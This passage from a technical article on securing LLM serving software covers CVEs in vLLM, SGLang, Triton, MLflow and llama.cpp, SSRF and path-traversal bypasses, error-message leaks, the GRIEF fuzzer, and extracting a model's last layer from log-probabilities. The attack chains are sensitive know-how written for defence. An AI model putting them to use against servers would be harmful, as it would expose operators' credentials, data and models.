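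llama.cpp's ordinary HTTP server had a related flaw that a client could reach through JSON. One parameter of its text-generation endpoints sets how many old tokens the server discards when the model's context is full. The server took the number from the request without checking that it was not negative, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026). A negative number is a perfectly good integer, but it made the server write outside its memory. Averlon's *CVE-2026-21869* notes that no fix existed when the flaw was published in January 2026, so anyone with a build from that time should move to a later one and confirm that it includes a fix.

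Programmers often give 0 or −1 a special meaning, such as "none", "no limit" or "use the default". When an endpoint accepts such a number from a client, the client can choose the special case, which usually has the fewest checks. Tests of an endpoint should therefore include zero, a negative number, and a number just above each limit.

### Valid requests that fail together

Requests that are harmless individually can interfere with each other, because a model server handles many at once and they share the GPU, the KV cache and the scheduler. Unlike the flaws described so far, the resulting failures involve no argument that a careful enough check could have rejected.

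Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, searched for such failures with a program called GRIEF. It is a fuzzer, meaning that it generates large numbers of test inputs and looks for any that cause a failure. Most fuzzers vary a single input, such as a file. GRIEF varies a whole timetable of requests, which specifies when each client sends, waits, cancels or disconnects. It makes three kinds of change:

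- It shifts events in time, so that different requests overlap.
- It adds, removes or alters events, for example by cancelling a request halfway through.
- It joins pieces of several timetables, for example one that fills the cache and another that then puts it under pressure.

GRIEF also watches response times, memory use and cache events, and builds on the timetables that put the server under the most strain.

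Failures are hard to detect because a language model's wrong answers look much like its right ones, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. GRIEF uses several tests, which fuzzing researchers call oracles. The test that needs the least computation looks for visible trouble such as timeouts, extreme delays and corrupted text. GRIEF then replays any suspicious timetable with random choices turned off and finds the first token where the new answer differs from the old. If the two tokens were almost equally likely, small rounding differences can explain the change, so GRIEF dismisses the case.

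Suppose the original answer contained "63" where the replay has "87". GRIEF compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the replay gives to each. If "87" has a probability of 0.50 and "63" has 0.49, the difference is ln(0.50/0.49), or about 0.02, which is a near tie. If "63" has a probability of only 0.001, the difference is about 6.2, which is too large to come from rounding. The third oracle inspects the KV cache directly for signs such as one adapter's data appearing under another. GRIEF reports these signs only if they recur in at least two thirds of the replays.

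Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, using a small model with half a billion weights. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the servers' developers confirmed 10, and two have CVE numbers. Their table, however, adds up to 13:

| Kind of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| corrupted state or broken isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| extreme slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 |
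| crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The confirmed cases do add up to 10, so the two missing findings are presumably unconfirmed.

### One client against eight

To measure a slowdown in vLLM, the researchers kept eight ordinary clients running and added one attacker, who sent the same valid request repeatedly, one at a time. Before the attack, the ordinary clients completed 3,618 requests and typically waited 12.1 milliseconds for the first token. During 47 minutes of the attack, only 16 of their requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server stayed up and reported no errors, and waiting times returned to normal once the attacker stopped.

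Zhao and colleagues describe this as a 1,361-fold delay, although their medians give a ratio of about 1,550. Either multiple depends heavily on the set-up. A tiny model on a fast GPU produces its first token almost immediately, so the same 18.8 seconds would be a smaller multiple for a large model that normally takes longer. Only 16 requests made any progress in 47 minutes, which is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the baseline.

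The attacker's request added CPU work to the loop that drives the engine for every client, and the operating system kept suspending that loop. While the loop was suspended, the GPU sat idle. vLLM's scheduler could not restore fairness because it runs inside the same loop. The researchers withheld the exact parameters.

In SGLang, GRIEF took about two minutes to find a timetable of 53 valid events that crashed the server. The same timetable crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. It combined heavy cache use, prompts of very different lengths, and a burst of requests for several adapters. Under this load, the scheduler's record of active adapters no longer matched the adapters in memory, and an internal check ended the process. The log contained mostly normal activity just before the crash, so an operator would struggle to identify the requests that caused it.

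### Wrong answers for someone else

In the most worrying findings, one client's request changes the answer another client receives. To test one of these flaws, CVE-2026-7141 in vLLM's KV cache, the researchers gave a larger model school mathematics problems with known answers. They ran each problem alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request that triggered the flaw, ten times each.

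In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her mother. The model correctly answered 87 every time when the problem ran alone, but answered 63 every time when it ran alongside the trigger, because it left the first 24 out of the total. The reply was fluent and gave no sign of the error. Running ordinary requests alongside the problem did not have this effect.

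The paper calls this contamination and describes one symptom as a wrong value copied from another request, but its experiments support a narrower claim. When the researchers replaced the trigger's text with two quite different texts, the wrong answers stayed identical to the last bit. The attacker can therefore spoil an answer but apparently cannot choose what it becomes, and the experiment doesn't show one client's text reaching another. A wrong answer can still do damage if a person or program acts on it. Timing leaks from a shared cache are a separate problem.

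The tests covered vLLM 0.18.0 and 0.19.0 and SGLang 0.5.10.post1, and operators should check whether their version fixes CVE-2026-7141. Eight hours of testing with one small model can't show how common such faults are, and how much harm they do depends on how an operator separates customers and limits their use. But the confirmed cases show that a server can't rely on checking each request alone, because the values in these requests were acceptable and the fault lay in how the server combined them.

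### Limits before allocation, and quotas per caller

The cheapest place to stop a harmful value is before the server has spent anything on it. The toy service's /predict can check its input with a schema that includes limits:

```python
from typing import Annotated
from pydantic import BaseModel, Field

Number = Annotated[float, Field(ge=-1e6, le=1e6, allow_inf_nan=False)]

class PredictRequest(BaseModel):
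    inputs: Annotated[list[Number], Field(min_length=3, max_length=3)]

@app.post("/predict")
async def predict(request: PredictRequest):
    x = torch.tensor(request.inputs, dtype=torch.float32)
    return {"outputs": model(x).tolist()}
```

FastAPI now rejects any list that does not contain exactly three numbers between minus one million and one million. But it checks the list only after reading and parsing the whole request body, so a reverse proxy or the web server should limit the body's size first.

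The range also keeps the numbers finite. 1e39 is valid JSON, but it is larger than any 32-bit floating-point number, so PyTorch converts it to infinity. If a client sent it as both of the first two inputs, the original toy model would subtract infinity from infinity and get NaN ("not a number"). Every comparison between NaN and a limit is false, so a check that rejects values above a maximum lets NaN through. A JSON schema can't check the numbers in tensors that arrive as bytes, but developers can check them with `torch.isfinite` after loading.

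Before allocating memory, the server should check that the number of dimensions and the width match what the model expects, and that the product of the dimensions and the bytes per number is under the limit. In C and C++, this multiplication can overflow. Two dimensions of 4,294,967,296 multiply to 2⁶⁴, which an unsigned 64-bit integer stores as 0, so the check passes. Setting a maximum for each dimension prevents this. The server should also check that each index is at least 0 and less than the size of the dimension it refers to.

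Quotas limit resource use that adds up over many requests, but a quota on simultaneous requests would not have stopped the attacker in the vLLM experiment, who only ever had one. The server would have to measure work, such as tokens requested or processor time used, and count it against the caller's account. It could also set a deadline for each request and cancel any that run over. The server would have passed a health check during the attack, so operators would notice the starvation sooner if they measured how long each customer waits for a first token.

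None of these limits would prevent the corrupted answers, which came from a fault in the cache. Until developers fix such a fault, operators can keep customers who don't trust each other on separate servers, but this requires more GPUs for the same traffic.

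## Arguments that name files and addresses

A file path or web address can do harm because the server looks it up using its own access, which is usually much broader than the client's. The string contains no code and is short enough to pass a size limit.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. To let it store them, the company had given it permission to write to any file in its own directory, which also held the billing records.

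One customer told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the company lost its billing records.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It had some authority from the customer and some from the company, and no way to specify which one it was using. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the company gave the compiler extra permission. Model servers can go wrong in the same way. A function that fetches images may be harmless on a test machine but dangerous when moved, unchanged, to a cloud machine with access to company storage.

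Tymshare's first repair let a program choose, for each file, whether to use its own authority or the customer's. But some programs needed more than two kinds of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and could not give it a capability for the billing file without already having one. Web endpoints mostly pass names, so a model server has to check them.

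### From an image address to cloud credentials

Many models accept images, and a client can often send the web address of an image instead of the image itself. If the server fetches any address it receives, an attacker can use it for server-side request forgery (SSRF):

1. The attacker sends a request whose image address points to a machine they cannot reach themselves, such as an internal database.
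2. The server looks up the host name and opens a connection. The operator's firewall doesn't block it, because the connection starts inside the network.
3. The internal machine replies, as it would to any other machine on the network.
4. The server returns some or all of the reply to the attacker.

An image loader may reject an internal machine's reply because it isn't an image, so the attacker learns only that something answered. Security researchers call this blind SSRF, and it can still do damage if the internal machine acts on the request. Corgea's *vLLM vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) through MediaConnector* gives an example from llm-d, a system that runs vLLM on a cluster. An attacker could make vLLM send false figures about its KV cache to an internal management endpoint and destabilize the system.

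The most valuable target is often the cloud metadata service. A virtual machine on Amazon's cloud, for example, can request information about itself from a fixed address, 169.254.169.254, which outsiders cannot reach. The response can include temporary credentials for the role the operator has given the machine, which might allow it to read model weights from cloud storage. An attacker who obtains these credentials through SSRF can generally use them from another machine to do anything the role permits until they expire.

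A private network does not prevent this, because the model server is already inside it. Even if the server is not open to the internet, a public application's users can choose what the server fetches if the application passes their image links to it.

### SGLang's unchecked image addresses

In SGLang, the /v1/chat/completions endpoint for multimodal generation used the `image_url` from a request without checking it. A request could make the server fetch from the network or read files on its disk. The field probably allowed both because image-loading functions often accept either a web address or a local path. This flaw, CVE-2026-15974, was among the six that CERT/CC published without a patch in July 2026.

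INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15974* (2026) lists SGLang versions through 0.5.15 as affected and gives a severity score of 6.5. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-15974* (2026), that score is based on the assumptions that the attacker has an ordinary user's access and that the harm stays within SGLang. Both assumptions are doubtful, because anyone can use a server that has no API key, and SSRF by definition reaches other machines. Without these assumptions, the score would be 8.6.

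It is unclear whether a patch now exists. Wiz's *CVE-2026-15974*, an AI-generated page, lists the flaw as fixed after version 0.5.15 but does not identify the version that fixed it. HOL (2026) last checked the flaw's official record on November 3, when it had not changed since August 4. Operators should assume that their version is vulnerable unless its release notes mention the CVE number. In the meantime, they can block the server's outgoing connections, which stops the fetches but not the file reads. They can limit the file reads by running SGLang under an account that can open only the files it needs.

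### MLflow and the attacks of August 2026

MLflow is an open-source platform for managing machine-learning models. Its users can set up a webhook, a web address that MLflow notifies of events such as the creation of a model. A test endpoint sends a trial notification and returns the recipient's reply. This helps users debug a webhook, but it also lets an attacker read the reply from any internal service that MLflow contacts.

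At first, MLflow did not check webhook addresses at all, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026). Version 3.10.0 added a check that required HTTPS, looked up the host name and rejected any IP address that was not public. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-64849*, which reprints the developers' advisory, describes two ways around it:

- **Redirects.** A web server can answer a request by sending the client to another address. An attacker could register a public address that passed the check and then redirected MLflow to an internal one, which MLflow never checked.
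- **DNS rebinding.** MLflow looked up the host name once for the check and again for the connection. The owner of a domain controls the answers, so an attacker could give a public IP address the first time and a private one the second.

Some kinds of redirect also made MLflow repeat its original POST request at the new address. An attacker could use these redirects to send commands to internal management services, such as a command to shut down a program.

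The attacker needed no login on a default installation. According to Rapid7 (2026), servers with MLflow's built-in authentication turned on required valid credentials, and the flaw dates back to version 3.3.0.

One researcher reported the flaw privately on June 12, 2026, and another reported it publicly on June 26. Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026) dates the flaw's disclosure to August 2. MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), the official record, appeared on August 17 with a severity score of 9.3.

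Within hours, the security company watchTowr detected attackers scanning the internet for MLflow servers. It saw them through Attacker Eye, its worldwide network of honeypots (decoy systems that record what attackers do). Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, quotes watchTowr as saying that attackers were reaching cloud metadata services and taking credentials and other secrets. On August 19, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under attack. Federal agencies had two weeks to patch it, according to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*.

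None of these reports identifies a victim or gives the number of servers that had credentials stolen. Honeypot data is good evidence of what attackers were after, but it can't show how often the attacks succeeded on real systems.

MLflow 3.15.0 fixed the flaw by checking the IP address at the other end of each connection, including those opened by redirects, before sending any data. But four further reports showed that the check could miss a private IPv4 address embedded in an IPv6 address. Version 3.16.0 fixed this in September, and operators on IPv6 networks need at least that version. Anyone who ran an exposed older version should also replace the machine's credentials, since upgrading does not revoke stolen ones.

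### Checking an address

A full check has seven steps, each of which closes a different bypass:

| Step | Bypass it closes |
|---|---|
| 1. Permit only HTTPS | an address that names a file on the server's own disk |
| 2. Permit only listed hosts | an address on any machine the attacker likes, as in TorchServe's model download |
| 3. Look up the host name and check every IP address it returns | an ordinary-looking name that points to an internal machine |
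| 4. Refuse private, local and metadata addresses, including IPv4 addresses inside IPv6 ones | direct requests to internal services, and the IPv6 forms that MLflow 3.15.0 missed |
| 5. Connect to the IP address that passed the check | DNS rebinding |
| 6. Refuse redirects, or repeat steps 1 to 5 for each one | a permitted address that redirects to an internal one, as in MLflow and, according to OX Security's *CVE-2026-63764*, LMDeploy |
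| 7. Limit the size and duration of the download | an endless or very slow file |

The check and the request must also interpret the address in the same way. vLLM parsed an address to find its host and compared the host with the permitted list, but then passed the original text to its HTTP client, which could parse it differently. GitLab lists the resulting flaw, CVE-2026-24779, as fixed in version 0.14.1, with a severity score of 7.1. Vulners' *CVE-2026-25960 SSRF Protection Bypass in vLLM* explains that after this fix, the check and the client still parsed some addresses differently, so an attacker could still get past the check. A safer design parses the address once and builds the request from the parsed parts.

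If the operator controls every host on the list, steps 3 to 5 add little, because outsiders can't change where those names point. But a public service whose customers link to images all over the web can't make such a list, so it depends heavily on those three steps. An operator who keeps images on an internal server needs an exception to step 4 that names the server exactly.

Clients can avoid the problem by sending the image itself, encoded in base64. This comes close to Hardy's capabilities, because a client can send only data it already has. The server still has to limit the request size, but it doesn't have to fetch anything.

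Operators can limit the damage if a check fails. Wiz recommends filtering the server's outgoing connections and requiring the second version of Amazon's metadata service. That version gives information only to callers with a token, and getting a token requires a type of request that a simple image fetch cannot send. Giving the machine a role with very few permissions also reduces what an attacker can gain.

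### What vLLM leaves to the operator

vLLM has a setting for step 2, `--allowed-media-domains`, which lists the domains from which the server may fetch media. It does nothing until the operator fills it in. vLLM also follows redirects unless the operator sets `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS` to 0, so on a server with only the domain list, a redirect from a permitted site can lead anywhere. Turning redirects off has a cost, since some legitimate image links redirect to a second domain. The operator then has to list that domain and tell clients to use it directly.

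By default, vLLM rejects a download as soon as it exceeds 256 MB. It also limits compressed audio files to 25 MB. For local files, the operator can specify a permitted directory with `--allowed-local-media-path`, but according to OSV, that setting does not affect network fetches.

vLLM's security guide offers no setting for steps 3 to 5. An operator who can't list every domain therefore needs a firewall that stops the server from connecting to internal machines and the metadata address.

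These settings protect only code that uses them. Vulners' *CVE-2026-34753* describes how vLLM's batch runner, which processes a file of many requests, fetched addresses without the check from version 0.16.0 until 0.19.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026) records a similar flaw in the code for one family of models, MiMo-V2-Omni. That code used its own loader for images and audio, which ignored both the domain list and the permitted directory, so a client could also read any file that the vLLM process could read. vLLM fixed this in version 0.26.0. Developers may write another loader whenever they add support for a new model, so a reviewer should look for every place where the server opens a file or an address, not just test the main loader.

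### Checking a path

SGLang's image endpoints had a file-upload flaw, CVE-2026-7302. According to Antiproof, the server saved each upload under a name made of a request number and the client's filename. That filename could contain `../`, which means "go up one directory", so a client could make the server write a file outside its upload folder. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-7302* (2026) gives a severity score of 9.1 and lists versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.12 as affected. The attacker needed no login and could write anywhere the server could. An attacker could use such a flaw to put a malicious weight file where an endpoint like the toy's /load_weights would find it.

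SGLang could have ignored the client's filename and made up its own. When an endpoint does need a path from the client, it should first resolve the path, which means working out which file it really refers to, and then confirm that the file is in a permitted directory:

```python
from pathlib import Path

MODEL_DIR = Path("/srv/models").resolve()

def checked_path(name: str) -> Path:
    path = (MODEL_DIR / name).resolve()
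    if not path.is_relative_to(MODEL_DIR):
        raise HTTPException(status_code=400)
    return path
```

If a client sends `small.pt`, the function returns `/srv/models/small.pt`. If it sends `../models-old/small.pt`, the path resolves to `/srv/models-old/small.pt`, which the function rejects. A simpler test that only checked whether the text begins with `/srv/models` would accept both. `is_relative_to` compares whole directory names, so it distinguishes `models` from `models-old`.

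`resolve()` also follows symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. Without this step, a link inside the permitted directory could lead anywhere on the disk. Someone who can write to the directory could still replace a file with a link after the check but before the server opens it, so only administrators should have write access.

Often the client doesn't need to send a path at all:

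```python
MODELS = {
    "small": MODEL_DIR / "small.safetensors",
    "large": MODEL_DIR / "large.safetensors",
}
```

The client sends `small` or `large`, and the server looks up the matching file. It returns an error for any other string, so it never resolves a path supplied by the client.

Neither method checks whether the client is allowed to use the file. If all customers' uploads are in one directory, a path check will let one customer open another's file, and the server is again a confused deputy. The server should record who owns each upload and compare the owner with the caller on every request for the file.

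## What the JSON response gives away

Library developers write return values and error messages for other developers, but a serving layer that converts them to JSON sends them to anyone who can make a request. If a client of the toy service's `POST /call` endpoint names the method `state_dict`, which programmers use to save a model, the reply contains all the model's weights. For a real model, it would contain only a sample, because PyTorch abbreviates large tensors when it prints them. If the client names `parameters`, the reply contains the returned object's type and its address in the server's memory, because Python has no more useful text form for it.

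Leaking model weights is plainly harmful, but leaking a seemingly minor detail such as a memory address can also help an attacker take over the server. Researchers found takeover attacks on both Triton and vLLM that depended on a detail of this kind.

### The name in Triton's error message

The two processes of Triton's Python backend exchange data through a region of shared memory, which has a name ending in a long random identifier. In 2025, Wiz found that a remote client without a login could learn this name and use it:

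1. The client sends a very large request. The backend tries to enlarge its shared memory, fails, and returns an error message containing the region's full name.
2. The client registers the name with Triton's shared-memory feature. This is a documented way to avoid sending large tensors over the network: a client puts its input in a region of its own, and Triton reads it there and can write the output there too. Triton did not check whether a region belonged to a client or to Triton itself.
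3. The client sends ordinary inference requests that use the region for input or output. Triton then reads from the backend's private memory or writes to it.
4. That memory holds the messages and control data that the two processes exchange. By altering them, the client could make the backend misbehave and eventually run code.

Wiz fully explained the read and write access but withheld the details of the last step, the takeover. For that step, it named two approaches, corrupting data structures that contain pointers and forging messages between the processes.

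Wiz reported the chain on May 15, 2025, and NVIDIA published patches for CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334 on August 4. Operators need version 25.07 or later of both the server and the Python backend, even if they have no Python models, because several other backends use the Python backend internally.

An attacker needed both the leaked name and the missing check to achieve much. A stranger who knows the name can't directly open shared memory on someone else's machine. Without the name, the missing check is nearly useless, because the identifier in Wiz's example is in a format with 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values. The name therefore worked as a password, although it looked like a label. Once a client supplied it, Triton became a confused deputy and opened the region with its own authority.

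The check at registration is the more important of the two repairs. A memory region's name can also leak through a log file or a different error message, but an attacker can't use it this way if Triton refuses to register its own regions.

### A memory address in vLLM's replies

When a client sent vLLM a damaged image, vLLM passed it to PIL, a Python image library, which raised an error because it could not identify the format. The error text included the memory address of the object that held the image, and vLLM returned that text to the client.

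Operating systems load a program's memory at random addresses, a defence called address space layout randomization (ASLR). An attacker who can overwrite memory then doesn't know which address to target, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the leaked address reduced the possibilities from 4 billion to about eight. If every wrong guess crashed the server and a restart took one minute, 4 billion attempts would take more than 7,000 years, and eight would take eight minutes.

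The attacker still needs a way to overwrite memory. A flaw in the code that decodes JPEG 2000 images provided one, and the two flaws together could let an attacker run code. The combination has a severity score of 9.8 and affected vLLM from version 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1.

The fix was a function, `sanitize_message`, that removes memory addresses from error messages. vLLM's developers applied it in four places in the code for OpenAI-compatible requests. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026) reproduces a report by the security researcher Kai Aizen, who found five other places that still returned the raw text. None of them was old code that the developers had overlooked:

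| Date in 2026 | Change to vLLM |
|---|---|
| January 9 | `sanitize_message` added |
| January 15 | new endpoint for requests in Anthropic's format, without it |
| March 2 | new endpoint for counting tokens, without it |
| May 12 | reorganized speech-to-text code, without it in two places |

The fifth place was in the code that streams replies in Anthropic's format. vLLM also had a general error handler that cleaned error messages, but FastAPI runs it only when the endpoint's function doesn't catch the error. The new endpoints caught their own errors and built their own replies, so the handler never ran. The speech-to-text code used WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections, and WebSocket messages don't pass through the handler.

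INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) lists the second flaw as fixed in 0.23.1rc0, a pre-release version, so operators should run a release later than 0.23.0. The flaw scores only 5.3, although it gives the client the same kind of address as the first flaw did. This score covers the leak alone, while the first flaw's 9.8 also counted what an attacker could do with the leak. An operator who sorts flaws by score would put the second one far down the list, which is reasonable only if there is no memory flaw that an attacker could combine with it.

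`sanitize_message` matched only one way of writing an address, so Aizen also proposed removing any long hexadecimal number. A second proposal was to clean every outgoing error in one central place. Both changes would help, but the filter would still be a denylist. Neither the original pattern nor Aizen's broader one would have removed the name in Triton's error message, because that name is not written as an address.

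### Endpoints that return the configuration

Operators often want to confirm which settings a running server is using, and the quickest endpoint to write for this returns the whole settings object. SGLang's documentation shows a complete reply from `/server_info`. Its hundreds of settings include `api_key`, `admin_api_key` and `ssl_keyfile_password`, all empty because the example server has no keys.

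In CVE-2026-15977, an SGLang endpoint returned API keys and information about the file that holds the server's private encryption key. This happened on servers with an administrator key but no ordinary API key. CERT/CC published this flaw and five others in SGLang in July 2026, without a patch. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15977* (2026) gives it a score of 7.5 and lists versions up to and including 0.5.15 as affected.

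SGLang probably treated /server_info as an ordinary endpoint and left it open because no ordinary key was set. If so, the flaw would affect operators who had protected their control endpoints. The score reflects only the loss of secrets, but a stranger with the administrator key could also update the weights, and in the affected versions one of the endpoints for updating them could run code from a weight file.

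Wiz's AI-generated page, *CVE-2026-15977*, refers to a patch for versions after 0.5.15 but doesn't name the release. When HOL last checked the official record, on November 3, it had not changed since August. Operators should block /server_info at the reverse proxy and replace any key that the endpoint could have returned. Wiz's page also suggests setting an ordinary key, which should keep out people without one, but customers who hold it might still be able to read the response.

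A server can store a hash of each key instead of the key itself, and compare it with the hash of whatever key a client sends. If the keys are long and random, nobody can practically recover them from their hashes. An endpoint that returned the whole configuration would then reveal only the hashes of the keys.

vLLM's own /server_info, which exists only in development mode, is more careful. In version 0.14.0 it returns the full engine configuration and those of vLLM's environment variables whose names begin with `VLLM_`, except any whose name contains `KEY`. This keeps `VLLM_API_KEY` out of the reply. But it is a denylist, so if a developer later added a secret under a name that ended in `TOKEN` or `PASSWORD`, the endpoint would return it.

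vLLM's optional /tokenizer_info endpoint returns the tokenizer's settings and the chat template. This reveals little if anyone can download the model, because both are already public. But vLLM's developers warn that a private model's template may reveal how a company writes its prompts. Operators can leave the endpoint off unless a client needs it.

### Scores that reveal a model's width

A response can also leak information through numbers the client requested. Before a language model picks the next token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Many servers can return some of these scores, usually as log-probabilities, which clients use to judge the model's confidence or compare possible answers.

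The scores come from the model's last step. The model has by then condensed the prompt into a hidden vector, a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width. It multiplies this vector by a matrix *W* with one row of *h* numbers for each token:

scores = *W* × hidden vector

Suppose a tiny model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D, whose rows in *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts produce these scores:

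| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| second | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| third | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Token D's score in the third reply is 2 × 5 − 1 × 0 = 10. A client who sees only the last four columns can notice that the third reply is exactly twice the first minus the second. Every later reply will also be a combination of the first two, because any hidden vector of two numbers is a combination of (3, 1) and (1, 2). The four scores therefore vary in only two independent directions instead of four, which tells the client that the model's width is 2.

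The same method works on a large model. If the model has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000, each full reply is a list of 128,000 scores, but any set of replies has at most 4,096 independent directions. A client needs slightly more than 4,096 replies to see the number of independent directions stop rising. Because servers round their numbers, the replies are not exact combinations of these directions, so the client counts only directions clearly larger than the rounding errors. Log-probabilities differ from raw scores by the same amount for every token in a reply, so subtracting the first token's value from all the others removes the difference.

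The client also learns most of *W*. In the example, the first two replies, placed side by side as columns, equal *W* multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. The client therefore knows the last layer up to a change of coordinates, but learns nothing about the earlier layers. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are public, the last layer has 128,256 × 4,096 numbers, or about 525 million of the model's 8 billion. This leak is much smaller than the one caused by SGLang's weight-broadcast flaw, which exposed the whole model.

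In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) carried out this attack on commercial services. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only a few top tokens, but it also let clients add a chosen amount to any token's score. The researchers used this to raise each token into the top few, then subtracted the amount they had added. For less than $20, they recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about the attack.

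Returning only the top few scores is a weak limit if clients can influence which tokens reach the top, and it fails if another endpoint lets them name the tokens. A client can find the model's hidden width by repeatedly getting scores for the same part of the vocabulary, provided that part contains more tokens than the width. vLLM's `/generative_scoring`, which needs no API key, computes probabilities for tokens that the client chooses. The operator of a private model should block it or limit how many tokens a request may name. If an operator turns on SGLang's `enable_return_hidden_states`, which is off by default, a client who receives a hidden vector could find the width by counting its numbers.

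### Replies that come too quickly

A reply's timing can leak information even if its text is harmless. When customers share vLLM's prompt cache, one of them can test guesses about another's prompt by timing the replies (CVE-2025-46570). VLLM's developers cite a ROC AUC of 0.99 for eight shared tokens, which means that a randomly chosen right guess gets a faster reply than a randomly chosen wrong one 99 percent of the time.

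An attacker can't use this to read arbitrary text, because eight unknown tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 have 10⁴⁰ possible combinations. The danger is greatest when most of the prompt is predictable. Suppose a law firm's software begins every prompt with the same instruction, followed by one of 500 company names. An attacker who knows the instruction can test all the names with 500 requests. At 0.99, about five of the 499 wrong names would look faster than the right one, leaving the attacker with a short list. Repeating the measurement is awkward because each guess also enters the cache and makes the next identical request fast.

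Some servers report cache hits in their replies, so an attacker doesn't have to infer them from response times. In the example in SGLang's documentation, the reply from `/generate` includes `cached_tokens`, the number of prompt tokens the server found in its cache. If customers share a cache, this number could show a client how much of a guessed prompt matched another customer's, without the network noise that affects timing. Operators with several customers should remove this field from replies or keep the customers' caches separate.

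vLLM keeps different customers' cache entries separate with a secret salt in the request's `cache_salt` field. The server stores the cache in blocks and finds each block by a hash that also depends on the blocks before it, so adding the salt to the first block's hash changes all the later hashes too. Anyone who learns a customer's salt can bypass this protection, so vLLM's developers recommend a random 256-bit value and warn against using user names or account numbers.

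An operator can give each user a separate salt, or give one salt to a whole company whose employees may share results. Larger groups reuse more of the cache, but their members are less protected from each other. Customers who send no salt all share one pool, so the operator's gateway should add the salt to every request.

A related feature can leak content directly. vLLM lets clients attach an identifier to an image or recording, and uses it to look up the item in its caches without examining the data. If two customers send different images under the same identifier, vLLM discards the second image and answers from the first, so someone who deliberately reuses another customer's identifier gets a reply based on that customer's image. The salt separates the prompt cache, but vLLM's developers list two more caches with this problem, one for processed media and one for the media encoder's output.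 Long random identifiers prevent guessing. A gateway can also delete the field so that vLLM identifies each item by its contents, which takes some extra computation.

### Choosing what to return

A developer can control replies with an allowlist, just as for functions and addresses. In the toy service, suppose `settings` is a dictionary of everything the operator specified at start-up, including keys:

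```python
import logging, uuid
from fastapi.responses import JSONResponse

class ServerInfo(BaseModel):
    name: str
    max_input_length: int

@app.get("/server_info", response_model=ServerInfo)
async def server_info():
    return settings

@app.exception_handler(Exception)
async def report_error(request: Request, exc: Exception):
    reference = uuid.uuid4().hex
    logging.error("Request failed, reference %s", reference, exc_info=exc)
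    return JSONResponse(
        status_code=500,
        content={"error": "internal error", "reference": reference},
    )
```

An endpoint is safer if it returns only named fields. FastAPI compares the dictionary with `ServerInfo` and drops every field that the class doesn't list. If a developer later adds a password to `settings`, the password stays on the server. The same filtering would remove `cached_tokens` from replies to customers.

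The server should send the client a random reference number instead of the error text, and log the full error under the same number so support staff can find it. The log then needs protection because it holds the details withheld from clients. As in vLLM, the error handler that does this doesn't run for endpoints that catch their own errors, and it doesn't cover WebSocket messages, so both need the same treatment separately. When the mistake is the client's, such as sending a list of two numbers where the model takes three, the response should include a useful message written by the developer, not the library's own error text.

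An endpoint should return internal values only to callers who need them. A monitoring program may need cache statistics, and a training program may need log-probabilities, but a customer's chat application usually needs neither. Operators can require a separate credential for detailed replies. For a private model, they can also limit the number of scores in each reply and track how many scores each customer collects over time, because an attacker needs thousands of normal-looking replies to extract the model's last layer.

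## How many model servers are exposed and attacked

A flaw in a model server does little harm if no attacker can reach the server. Researchers scan the internet to count the servers that strangers can reach, and set up decoys to watch what attackers do. News reports about this work often run together four facts about a server:

- It is reachable, meaning that it accepts connections from anywhere on the internet.
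- It has no authentication, so it does what strangers ask.
- It has a known flaw.
- Someone has attacked it.

A model server can be reachable, open, vulnerable or successfully attacked, and these are separate conditions. A server behind a login page is reachable but not open. An up-to-date server without a login is open to everyone, even if it has no known flaw. An attack may also fail.

### Counting servers that answer

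Paganini (2026) reports in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints in September 2026, and that only 2 percent of them, about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate. "Endpoint" here probably means a whole server, not a single route. Many model servers, including vLLM, check credentials only on some routes, so the other 98 percent may include servers that require credentials to run the model. The 2 percent figure also doesn't show how many servers had known flaws or had been attacked. Mysterium sells a VPN and advertises it beside its research, for example in Mažonaitė's (2026) article on an earlier scan, *Millions of Publicly Exposed .env Files Put Internet Services at Risk*.

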